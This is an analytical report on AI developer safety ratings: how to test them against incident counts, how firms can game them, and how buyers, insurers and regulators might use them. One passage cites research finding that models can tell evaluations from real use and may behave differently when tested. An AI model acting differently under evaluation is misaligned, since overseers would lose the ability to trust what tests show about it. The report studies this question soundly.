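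Developers shouldn't supply the outcome data used to test their safety ratings. According to the AI Incident Database, a company that catalogues its own incidents documents harms it may be sued for. Counts of banned accounts or removed content are also poor measures of outcomes, because they rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse.

The group should wait until mid-2029 to count incidents that happen in 2027. Some would still be missing then, but counting earlier would favour companies whose problems take longest to emerge.

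Adjusting incident counts for use matters when use is growing fast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurance company, estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, which would mean that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. With all the report's sources included, use grew 19-fold over that period, but leaving out a single source could lower that estimate to 15-fold or raise it to 34-fold. The group should therefore name its main measure of use beforehand and also report the results with a second measure.

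The rating should then be compared with two simple forecasts. One assumes that incidents depend only on use. The other assumes that each company's share of incidents stays the same as last year, adjusted for changes in use. A rating that predicts incidents no better than these forecasts is not much help to anyone who reads the news.

To compare the forecasts, let pᵢ be the share of incidents that a forecast gives to company i, nᵢ the number it actually has, and N the total. The score is

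(1/N) × Σ nᵢ ln pᵢ

The best forecast is the one with the score closest to zero. Under this rule, forecasters can expect to do best by giving the shares they believe. To turn grades into shares, the group could assume that each extra grade point halves a company's incidents per unit of use.

In this invented example, companies A, B and C have safety scores of 3, 1 and 2, and their use doesn't change.

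| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from use alone | 60% | 30% | 10% | −1.09 |
| Forecast from use and rating | 30% | 60% | 10% | −1.06 |
| Forecast from last year's incidents | 40% | 50% | 10% | −1.02 |
| Actual incidents | 8 | 9 | 3 | |

The rating predicts incidents better than use alone, so it contains some information, but last year's incidents predict them better still. Averaging the shares from the rating and from last year's incidents gives a score of −1.03, slightly worse than last year's incidents alone. In this example, a buyer who had a list of past incidents would gain nothing from the rating.

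No forecast should give a company a share of zero, because a single incident at that company would make the score infinitely bad. A company with no recorded incidents could get 1% instead. With only nine companies, one year's result would be weak evidence, so the group would have to repeat the exercise over several years and pool the results.

The assumption that a grade point halves the rate of incidents is arbitrary, and a rater might fairly object to losing because of it. Asking the raters for their own forecasts would be better. A rater that gives one developer a C+ and another an F should be able to say roughly how many more incidents it expects from the second.

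## How rated firms can raise a score without lowering the risk

The more buyers rely on safety ratings, the more a developer gains from a good one, and making its models safer may be the slowest and most expensive way to get it. Gaming means raising a score without a matching fall in risk, except by publishing evidence of good practice that the rater didn't know about. Publishing such evidence makes the score more accurate, so it is better treated separately, as disclosure.

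Suppose a rater gives points for outside testing of new models, and three developers raise their scores. The first hires testers and fixes what they find, so it becomes safer. The second has always used testers and now publishes their reports. It is as safe as before, but its old score was too low. The third only publishes a page about the value of outside testing, which is gaming the rating. A rater who could see everything inside each company would raise only the first developer's score, because they would already have counted the second's testing and would give no points for the third's page.

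Raters can't see inside a company, so a new document may be all they see, whether or not practice has changed. The company may not mean to deceive anyone. A policy team that fills the gaps a rater has pointed out may expect practice to follow, and sometimes it does.

### When gaming spoils a ranking

Suppose a firm's score is its quality, meaning how well it really manages risk, plus the points it gains from gaming. Let q be the standard deviation of quality across firms and g the standard deviation of the points from gaming. If gaming is unrelated to quality, the score's correlation with quality is

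q / √(q² + g²)

When gaming and quality vary equally, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or 0.71. It rises to 0.89 if gaming varies half as much as quality, and falls to 0.45 if gaming varies twice as much.

Gaming distorts the ranking only when some firms gain more from it than others. If every firm gains ten points by gaming, the order stays correct. An inspector who visits the lowest-scoring firms first still visits them in the right order, but a buyer that requires a score of 60 now accepts firms that would have scored 50 without gaming. The order also stays correct if better firms gain more points from gaming, or if gaming adds fewer points than the gap between neighbouring firms.

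The ranking is least accurate when worse firms game more. If the score is the sum of quality and gaming, and the two have equal variance and correlation r, the score's correlation with quality is √((1 + r)/2). That is 0.87 when r is 0.5 and 0.5 when r is −0.5. r could plausibly be negative if firms split a fixed budget between safety work and looking safe, or positive if companies with good practices find it easier to write about them. Nobody has measured r for AI developers.

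### Writing to the criteria

SaferAI takes safety frameworks at face value, so a company can raise its SaferAI score by rewriting one document. Stelling and colleagues published their criteria and a suggested improvement for every score, which helps companies that want to improve but also those that only want to appear safer. A company could score 51% by copying its peers' best commitments, even if its staff did nothing differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation.

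They also found that companies outside the five leading developers have the best scores on 24 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may be able to learn from those companies. But a company with weaker models may also face less pressure to carry out its commitments, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish.

Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's and S&P let the banks that assembled pools of debt use their rating software, so a bank could adjust a pool until it only just earned the grade it wanted.

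xAI, which released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, shows how far practice can fall short of a promise. But it also shows that companies don't always write to please the rater. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber security tests, and xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 no longer named the three internal bodies that oversaw its framework. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria.

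California law now lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. This makes empty promises more expensive, but it also gives companies another reason to word their commitments cautiously, for example by changing "will" to "may".

A rating that covers a company's conduct as well as its written policies can catch some empty promises. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but its reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company. However, the institute reports that companies still earned some credit for signing commitments such as the Seoul pledge, which Mistral and Z.ai signed without ever publishing a framework.

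### Tuning to the test

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted a special version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released came about thirtieth when the site tested it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard errors above their true level. Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than safety, but a developer can also run any public safety benchmark in private as often as it likes and publish only the best score.

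*Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), describes a way to raise safety scores without tuning. They scored a large set of models for general ability and checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed those scores. Results on many of the benchmarks followed them very closely, so a developer could report progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model, which might also be more dangerous. Results on benchmarks of resistance to attack followed general ability much less closely. The work came from the Center for AI Safety, which also supplies some of the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index.

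In July 2026, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing" by presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. Reviewers also thought passing the safety benchmarks showed little more than "basic functionality".

A model may also behave better in tests than in real use without anyone at the company intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently during it, though this result doesn't prove that Gemini did.

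### Choosing and paying the rater

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings, and there is good evidence that this raises the ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until S&P began to charge issuers too, in 1974. S&P's ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

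Issuers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary rating and paying only for the highest. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If two raters make independent errors of the same typical size, the higher score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error. With three raters, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations.

Developers don't commission the AI ratings covered here, but they can choose which one to quote. IBM would mention its 95 from the transparency index, and G42 would mention its third place from SaferAI. A buyer who hears about only one rating from a supplier should discount it, because the supplier may have picked its most favorable one.

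Money affects some of the evidence behind the ratings. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outside testers whose work counts in the index. Testing is expensive and somebody has to pay for it, so the payments don't make the results wrong. In its latest survey, the institute asks companies about such ties, so reviewers can at least take them into account.

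A company can also raise its score by answering the institute's survey, because answering earns credit in itself. Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and finished 0.01 behind Z.ai, which did, so answering could have been enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead. Its answers might also have told reviewers something useful, in which case part of the gain would have reflected disclosure, but the credit for answering would have been the same either way.

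SaferAI's work for G42 created a different kind of conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the document that it later scored. G42 owes its third place to risk governance, where it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic. It got 90% on each of three governance criteria: a risk committee of senior managers, outside audits, and sharing information with governments and other companies. It averaged about 20% on the other three dimensions, and would rank fifth on those alone, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

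This can happen without cheating, because people who know the criteria tend to write a framework that meets them. G42 may also have set up a good committee and hired good auditors, in which case SaferAI's advice made it safer. The score would be the same whether or not it did, so a reader who wants to know if G42 is safer would have to find out what the committee has decided.

### Contesting the findings

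Rated firms sometimes help write the rules for their raters. In 2017 a group of large American companies published principles for security ratings through the US Chamber of Commerce, and the main vendors accepted them. The principles included a right for rated companies to dispute and correct their scores. This was a reasonable demand, because a scanner may wrongly attribute someone else's infected computers to a company, and the company is the one most likely to notice.

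Companies contest only the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a rater's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and every firm gets all the errors against it corrected but leaves the rest. The average score will be too high by about 0.4σ, but the variance of the errors will fall by about two thirds because the negative errors are gone. So contesting can make a ranking more accurate while it inflates every score. Contesting does more harm if only some firms have the staff to do it. In the transparency index, where companies' replies raised the average by nearly ten points, a firm could have fallen behind just because it didn't reply.

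Firms can contest the method as well as the facts. After coming last in Summer 2026, Mistral argued that the index penalised open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The objection is fair for one indicator, which covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, because a developer that publishes its weights can hardly do that. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

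Raters sometimes change old scores too, even when nobody has complained. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared copies of Refinitiv's ESG scores downloaded at different times and found widespread changes to scores for past years. Firms with higher scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original data. A researcher with only the rewritten data would have wrongly concluded that the original scores had predicted returns. Changes to AI ratings could mislead researchers in the same way, which is another reason to keep dated copies.

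### Real improvement after a poor rating

Some firms respond to a bad rating by improving. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred American firms when KLD expanded its environmental ratings to companies it had not covered before. The study measured the response by toxic emissions, so a firm couldn't look better just by writing a new policy. Firms that received poor ratings later improved more than other firms. Firms often improve after a bad year anyway, but these firms didn't choose when KLD would start rating them, which makes the result more convincing.

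The improvement came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that still had cheap ways to reduce pollution. If AI developers are similar, ratings will probably lead them to take easy steps, such as publishing a policy or answering a survey, more often than steps that would put them behind a competitor.

### The weakened promises to pause

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, PC Gamer reports. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls that update the policy's most significant yet. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks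 across the board".

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one didn't persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections planned for more capable models, such as security that would stop the most capable governments from stealing a model.

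Anthropic also says that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. SaferAI checks only that a commitment exists, so it would probably have rewarded this. By its own account, then, Anthropic passed up an easy chance to game its rating. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the new policy, says that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The new policy relies partly on public goals that are not binding. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them and choose the outside experts who review its risk reports.

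OpenAI made a narrower change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI argues that its own precautions have a limited effect once someone else has released an equally dangerous model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to move the risk of persuasion out of the framework.

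Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found similar reasoning in six companies' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, but only Anthropic and OpenAI explained it in any detail. The researchers doubt that a company can know enough about a competitor's model and safeguards to compare their risks. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot adds to the damage even if the first is just as bad. And if each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless company could lower standards across the industry.

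Companies have kept or strengthened some protections. Anthropic kept its protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) added a lower set of thresholds in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the same update raised the security standard for misuse.

Raters hardly penalised four developers for weakening a promise that raters value, so the retreat is weak evidence that ratings have little influence on developers. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01 in the edition that criticised its retreat, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. Meta's grade in that domain also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Reviewers may have found improvements elsewhere that outweighed the weakened promise. Even if they had lowered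 Anthropic's grade in that domain by a full letter, its overall score would have dropped by only 0.17, and it would still have finished first.

So the episode is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a serious penalty, but it does suggest that current ratings can't make a company keep a promise when doing so might mean losing its lead. Ratings seem to have more influence where companies have less to lose. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was affecting companies' internal discussions, after they had shown little interest in it at first. He is not a neutral source, though, and xAI stopped answering the survey in 2026.

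### Defences and what they cost

Raters could give more weight to outcomes, which a company can't improve by editing a document. They could penalize concealed incidents more than announced ones, to avoid rewarding companies for hiding them. But incidents are so few that a score based only on outcomes would mostly reflect luck.

Audits can check whether a company does what it says, but their reliability depends heavily on who appoints the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked.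 These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Few AI developers would accept that arrangement unless a regulator required it. An honest audit can also be too narrow. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Such a review could confirm that the company had run a test without showing that the test would detect a dangerous model.

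Firms find it harder to prepare for unannounced tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected test conditions and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A rater could buy access to a model through an ordinary account and send it unpublished requests that resemble normal use. This would catch a developer that submits a special version for testing, but it wouldn't reveal much about security or who can stop a release.

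Raters could also change their indicators from year to year. If a rater chose 20 of 100 possible indicators at random each year and kept the choice secret until it had collected the evidence, a company that had prepared for only 20 would on average have prepared for four of the rater's 20. To be confident of a high score, it would have to prepare for nearly all 100, which might take more effort than real improvement.

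The drawback of changing indicators is that scores from different years are no longer comparable. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. The transparency index changed its indicators, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in its 2025 average came from changes at the companies.

A rater that changes its indicators can avoid most of the confusion by scoring developers on both the old and new sets for one year. Suppose a developer scores 60 on the old set in 2026, 45 on the new set in the same year and 50 on the new set in 2027. Its published score falls from 60 to 50, but its score on the new set rises by five points.

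## How purchasers, insurers and investors could use a rating

A rating that companies can partly game may still be worth using, but only if it could change the buyer's choice and the benefit of the better choice would exceed its cost. For example, even an accurate rating is of no use to a hospital group that would keep its current supplier whatever the grade.

### Whether to switch supplier

Suppose a company's current AI supplier has a low rating and a 10% chance each year of causing an incident that would cost the company $1 million. A highly rated competitor has a 5% chance. The contract runs for one year, and switching costs $30,000. The expected loss is the probability of an incident times its cost, so it is $100,000 with the current supplier and $50,000 with the competitor. Switching reduces the expected loss by $50,000, so after the switching cost it saves the company $20,000 on average.

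But the rating may exaggerate the difference. If the present supplier's risk is really 6.5%, or 1.3 times the competitor's, switching reduces the expected loss by only $15,000, half the cost of switching. Switching breaks even if the present supplier's risk is 8%, or 1.6 times the competitor's.

The company doesn't know the true ratio. Let q be the probability that it is 2, and suppose that otherwise it is 1.3. Then

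expected saving = 50,000q + 15,000(1 − q)

This exceeds $30,000 when q is above 0.43. If the alternative is that the rating is worthless and both suppliers are equally risky, q must be above 0.6.

If the ratio is equally likely to be 2 or 1.3, switching gains the company $2,500 on average. If the company could learn the true ratio first, it would switch only when the ratio was 2, and would gain $10,000 on average. It could therefore spend up to $7,500 on finding out, for example by testing both products on its own work, though no real test would establish the ratio with certainty.

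Buyers can't calculate q from anything that raters of AI developers publish. They can more easily work backwards and ask whether the low-rated supplier is at least 60% riskier. A buyer might reasonably say yes when comparing xAI with Anthropic, which every rater places far apart. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only 0.27 of a grade point apart in the latest AI Safety Index, so the rating gives hardly any basis for an answer.

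The break-even ratio falls to 1.2 if either the company will stay with the new supplier for three years or an incident would cost $3 million, roughly the median annual loss from a cyber security breach according to the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank. A company choosing its first supplier has no switching cost, so a rating too weak to justify a change may still be good enough to decide between otherwise equal suppliers.

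### A developer's grade and the product's risk

A rating describes the developer, but the uses above assume that it describes the product. The latest AI Safety Index uses results for each company's flagship model as of early June, but a buyer may be using a smaller model or one released in November.

The same model can also be much riskier in one product than in another. Trout and colleagues contrast an agent that trades on its own for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. They also describe a safeguard called the "rule of two", which says an agent should be able to do no more than two of the following: handle untrusted input, read private data, and communicate with the outside or make important changes. An agent that reads customers' emails and account records but can't send or change anything is much less useful to a thief. The buyer decides what the agent can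 do, and that decision doesn't affect the developer's grade.

Suppose that a share s of the present risk depends on the developer, and that the competitor is R times as safe in that respect. Switching then reduces the total risk by a fraction

s(1 − 1/R)

If s is a half and R is 2, the risk falls by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%. This saves $25,000, so switching no longer pays, even though the rating is completely right about the developers. Having a person approve the agent's payments might halve the other half of the risk, which would save the same $25,000, perhaps for less than the cost of switching.

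The share s is probably even smaller for companies that buy a product another firm built on the developer's model, because that firm also makes many of the choices.

### What each use asks of a rating

Some uses need a much better rating than others. The table lists four, starting with the least demanding.

| Use | What the rating has to get right | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for questions | Where there might be a gap | A wasted enquiry |
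| Floor that excludes the worst | Which developers are clearly worse than the rest | Losing a good supplier or accepting a bad one |
| Contract term | How one developer changes over time | A dispute or a needless termination |
| Price | How much more likely an incident is | A wrong price on every contract |

Buyers can use a rating to find useful questions for a developer, even if it doesn't predict incidents. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Stelling and colleagues gave 0% for involving internal auditors to seven of the twelve companies they assessed. A buyer can ask a company about either issue, because it may have a good arrangement that it never published. eWeek suggests asking for current test results, incident procedures and an explanation of any important change to safety commitments.

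Raters agree most on which companies rank highest and lowest, and a minimum rating relies on that agreement. But it would currently change few business purchases. Trout and colleagues put the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at over 80% of the enterprise market for access to models, so most business buyers already use one of the three best-rated developers. A minimum rating can also backfire. Rejecting every company with an F would rule out Mistral, whose open models a hospital can run on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone.

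A contract that requires a certain grade needs a rating that is steady from year to year. If a customer had required OpenAI to keep its C+, the company would have broken the contract in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03. Requiring specific conduct, such as prompt notice of incidents, makes more sense, and the customer can use the rating to decide what to require.

Ratings are hardest to use for pricing insurance. Suppose an insurer expects $100,000 of claims a year from a typical customer and charges that amount, but gives customers of highly rated developers 25% off. If those customers' claims are only 10% lower, the insurer collects $75,000 to cover $90,000 of claims, and the discount attracts more of the same customers. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for specific controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Insurers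 can compare the claims of customers with and without such a control, but there seem to be no published claims data by developer grade.

### Sub-scores and conflicting ratings

A sub-score is more useful to a buyer than the total when it covers the buyer's risk more closely. Meta came fourth in the Summer 2026 index, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it got a D- for Current Harms, while they each got a C-. A company that wants a chatbot for the public should care more about Current Harms than about existential safety. The total weights the two domains equally, and six of the nine developers got an F for existential safety.

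Sub-scores are noisier, however, as OpenAI's drop from a B to a C- for Current Harms shows. A buyer should wait for a gap that is large or lasts for two editions, and should choose the sub-score before looking at the results.

When raters disagree, the buyer should check whether the disagreement affects the decision. In the example above, if one rating implies a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of 3, the company should switch either way. If one implies a ratio of 2 and the other implies no difference, the average saving is $25,000, and the company should stay unless it has reason to trust the first rater more.

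If the disagreement between raters matters, the buyer can follow the one that covers its main risk. If both raters cover that risk but judge it differently, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do with Meta's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, averaging their ratings hides the disagreement. The buyer will learn more by reading the disputed passages or asking the supplier about them.

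### Security scores in practice

Buyers and insurers have used cyber security scores for years. A SecurityScorecard case study describes an insurer that declines applicants with a C or lower before its underwriters review them. Bitsight's *Why Cyber Insurance Providers Need Security Ratings* claims that seven of the ten largest cyber insurers use the company's scores. Both documents are sales materials, and although they show that insurers use the scores, they don't show that insurance claims fell as a result.

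A minimum rating like this suits an insurer better than it suits most buyers. Most of the applicants an insurer rejects for falling below the minimum would not have had a breach, but the insurer loses only their premiums. A manufacturer that drops a specialised supplier for the same reason may have trouble replacing it.

There is only thin evidence that careful selection of customers and required security controls reduce insurers' claims. Trout and colleagues see signs of this in the loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The gap between the five groups with the lowest ratios and the five with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. Their interpretation may be right, but the results of any 20 insurers will vary widely, and a bad year will widen the gap. The evidence would be more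 convincing if the same five groups had the lowest ratios every year.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured German businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. Businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Neither finding separates the effect of scores from that of insurers' other practices, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have improved security much.

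One reason may be timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) points out that traditional policies can reward better security only when the customer signs or renews. A company that fixes its servers in March may have to wait until January for a lower premium. Insurers may also reward customers for improving a measured item that doesn't affect how often breaches happen. SecurityScorecard cautions that its findings for insurers are "correlations, not causal studies".

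### Insurance for AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) reports that since January 2026 a standard form has let them exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed. A few insurers do sell cover specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million.

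The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is one of the firms behind such cover. It writes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, tests agents against it and offers insurance, according to Insurance Journal (2025). TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist, says the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that AI systems make up). Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

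As written, AIUC-1 addresses the actual risk more directly than most safety ratings do. Trout and colleagues compare it with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards against them, and an agent has to reach set scores in quarterly outside tests. The lead author and two co-authors disclose that they work for AIUC, so they have an interest in the comparison. Trout and colleagues also concede that the standard is burdensome and changes often.

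AIUC has a reason to be lenient, because it earns money from the companies it certifies. Paying the claims would give it a reason to be strict, but TBPN Digest says traditional insurers back the policies, so AIUC may not bear the full cost of a bad certificate. There don't yet seem to be public claims data showing whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

None of this makes much use of developers' safety ratings. AIUC-1 assesses the agent a business deploys and leaves out controls at the company that made the model. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask, for example, how freely the agent acts, whether it deals with customers, and how well the person in charge understands it, but none of their questions is about the developer's safety rating.

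They also advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now, because one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. A business with such a policy would itself bear the risk that a developer's rating is meant to describe. It might also have to argue with its insurer about whether the model or the business's own settings caused the loss, which is often impossible to establish without good technical records.

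### Government contracts

The US government's latest terms for buying AI rely on testing models and requiring contractors to report changes. The General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, issued a contract clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run automated tests of a model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and can suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes the output less truthful.

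*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. They must also provide guidance if compliance depends on how the buyer sets up the model. These terms cover the product as the government uses it, so they avoid much of the mismatch between a developer's grade and a product's risk. A private buyer could ask for the same terms, though a small one may lack the staff to run tests and the bargaining power to get the right to suspend.

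Government buyers don't always want what safety raters reward. According to the law firm Baker Botts, an earlier draft of the clause, from March 2026, would have prohibited suppliers from maintaining safety restrictions. The Future of Life Institute, which graded Anthropic highest of the developers it rated, reports that the company lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

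### Investors

Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use their scores to judge exposure to AI risk, but there is little sign that investors trade on any AI safety grade. The share price may already reflect a grade that anyone can read for free, which would leave little to gain by trading on it. If a developer caused a catastrophe, its shareholders could lose no more than their stake and most of the harm would fall on other people, so an investor interested only in returns could believe a poor rating for catastrophic risk and still buy the shares.

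Investors have used a broader benchmark to question companies. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition of 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management. The investors use the alliance's assessments of 200 technology companies, which cover published AI principles, oversight and human rights. Since 2022, 52 of the 76 companies they approached have responded, and 31 have agreed to meet.

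In the first phase, 19 of 44 companies published their first AI principles. Some told the coalition privately that its pressure had started or hastened the work. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many would have published principles anyway, and doing so is one of the easiest ways to satisfy an investor. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of assessed companies with AI principles rose from 52 to 71, but the share of these companies whose principles mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%.

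The coalition now asks how companies put their principles into practice. Svystunova, who works on social issues at the asset manager Amundi, a leading member of the coalition, also wants investors to look for evidence of human oversight and continuing monitoring. The largest companies have been the least willing to talk. By November 2025, Microsoft was the only one of the five biggest technology companies actively engaging with the coalition, and the alliance describes Alphabet's and Meta's records as poor.

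## How regulators could use ratings, and whether raters need rules

A buyer that relies on a bad rating mostly harms itself and its customers, but a regulator that does so makes the same mistake about every company it supervises. Regulators could use safety ratings to choose whom to inspect, to inform the public, to decide who gets a licence or lighter rules, or to replace their own judgement. The evidence supports using ratings to help choose inspections, but it is much too weak to justify using them to grant licences or replace an official's judgement.

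### Choosing whom to inspect

The argument for using ratings to choose which developers to examine is that an agency can't examine all of them closely, and that poorly rated ones are more likely to have problems. If both are true, an agency that starts with the lowest-rated developers will find more problems with the same staff.

Ratings don't need to be very accurate to help an agency choose which developers to inspect. Suppose three of nine developers have a serious problem and the agency can inspect three. If it chooses at random, it will find one problem on average. A rating that raised the average to 1.5 would be worth using, even though the agency would still miss half the problems. Disagreement between raters does little harm either, because the agency can consider any developer that at least one rater puts near the bottom.

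An agency may not have to choose which AI developers to inspect. So few companies build the most powerful models that a well-funded agency could inspect them all every year. The sub-scores would then be more useful than the overall ratings, because they suggest what to look at inside each company.

An agency that inspects only low-rated developers will also make the rating look more predictive than it is. Suppose all nine developers have a one in three chance of a problem each year, whatever their rating. If the agency always inspects the lowest three, it will find about five problems in five years, all at low-rated developers, and the rating will seem to have predicted every one. Using one of the three inspections each year on a developer chosen at random from the other six would guard against this and produce the kind of outcome data that tests of ratings lack.

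### Informing the public

A government could publish a private rater's grades on its website to guide people who don't follow the industry. This assumes that readers understand what the grades cover and that the grades track harms they care about. A parent worried about chatbots could easily misread a grade that mostly reflects plans for catastrophic risks.

Ratings are already public, so by publishing them the government would mainly add its authority, and the evidence doesn't yet justify that. The government could do more good by publishing facts that raters can't get, such as which developers have reported incidents. If it does publish ratings, it should show several side by side, with a line on what each covers.

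### Licences and lighter rules

Making a rating a condition for a licence requires much more. The raters must agree on who passes, the pass mark must separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, and companies must not be able to reach it by gaming the rating.

If a law had required at least a C in the AI Safety Index for a licence, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have qualified in Summer 2026. Google DeepMind would have qualified by 0.01 of a grade point, and could have failed to qualify if one reviewer had graded it a full letter lower in one domain.

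Accepting more than one rater doesn't solve this. If two raters each pass half of all companies and their scores correlate at 0.54, as ESG raters' scores do on average, then about 34% of companies will pass with both and 66% with at least one (assuming scores follow bell curves). A law that accepts either rater would therefore let almost twice as many companies pass as one that requires both. At the 0.99 correlation of credit ratings, the figures would be 48% and 52%, so the choice would hardly matter.

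The law can also treat a company more leniently if a private body approves its product. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the first version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private organisation designated by the state's attorney general had certified the model. A developer that expected to pay $50 million a year in damages would have saved up to that amount with a certificate, even a meaningless one, and so would have had a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the immunity before passing the bill.

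### When the law relied on credit grades

The case for replacing official judgement entirely with ratings is that specialist raters know more than officials, can keep up with a fast-moving industry, and will be accurate to protect their reputations. This argument depends on somebody noticing when the raters are wrong. American financial regulators accepted much of it for decades.

Bank capital rules are the clearest example. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. Most of the Federal Reserve's references to credit ratings were in its capital requirements, according to *Section 939A*, a digest by the law firm Orrick. Under American rules that applied from 2002, a bank holding $100 million of mortgage securities needed $1.6 million of capital if the securities were rated AAA, $8 million if they were rated BBB and $16 million if they were rated BB.

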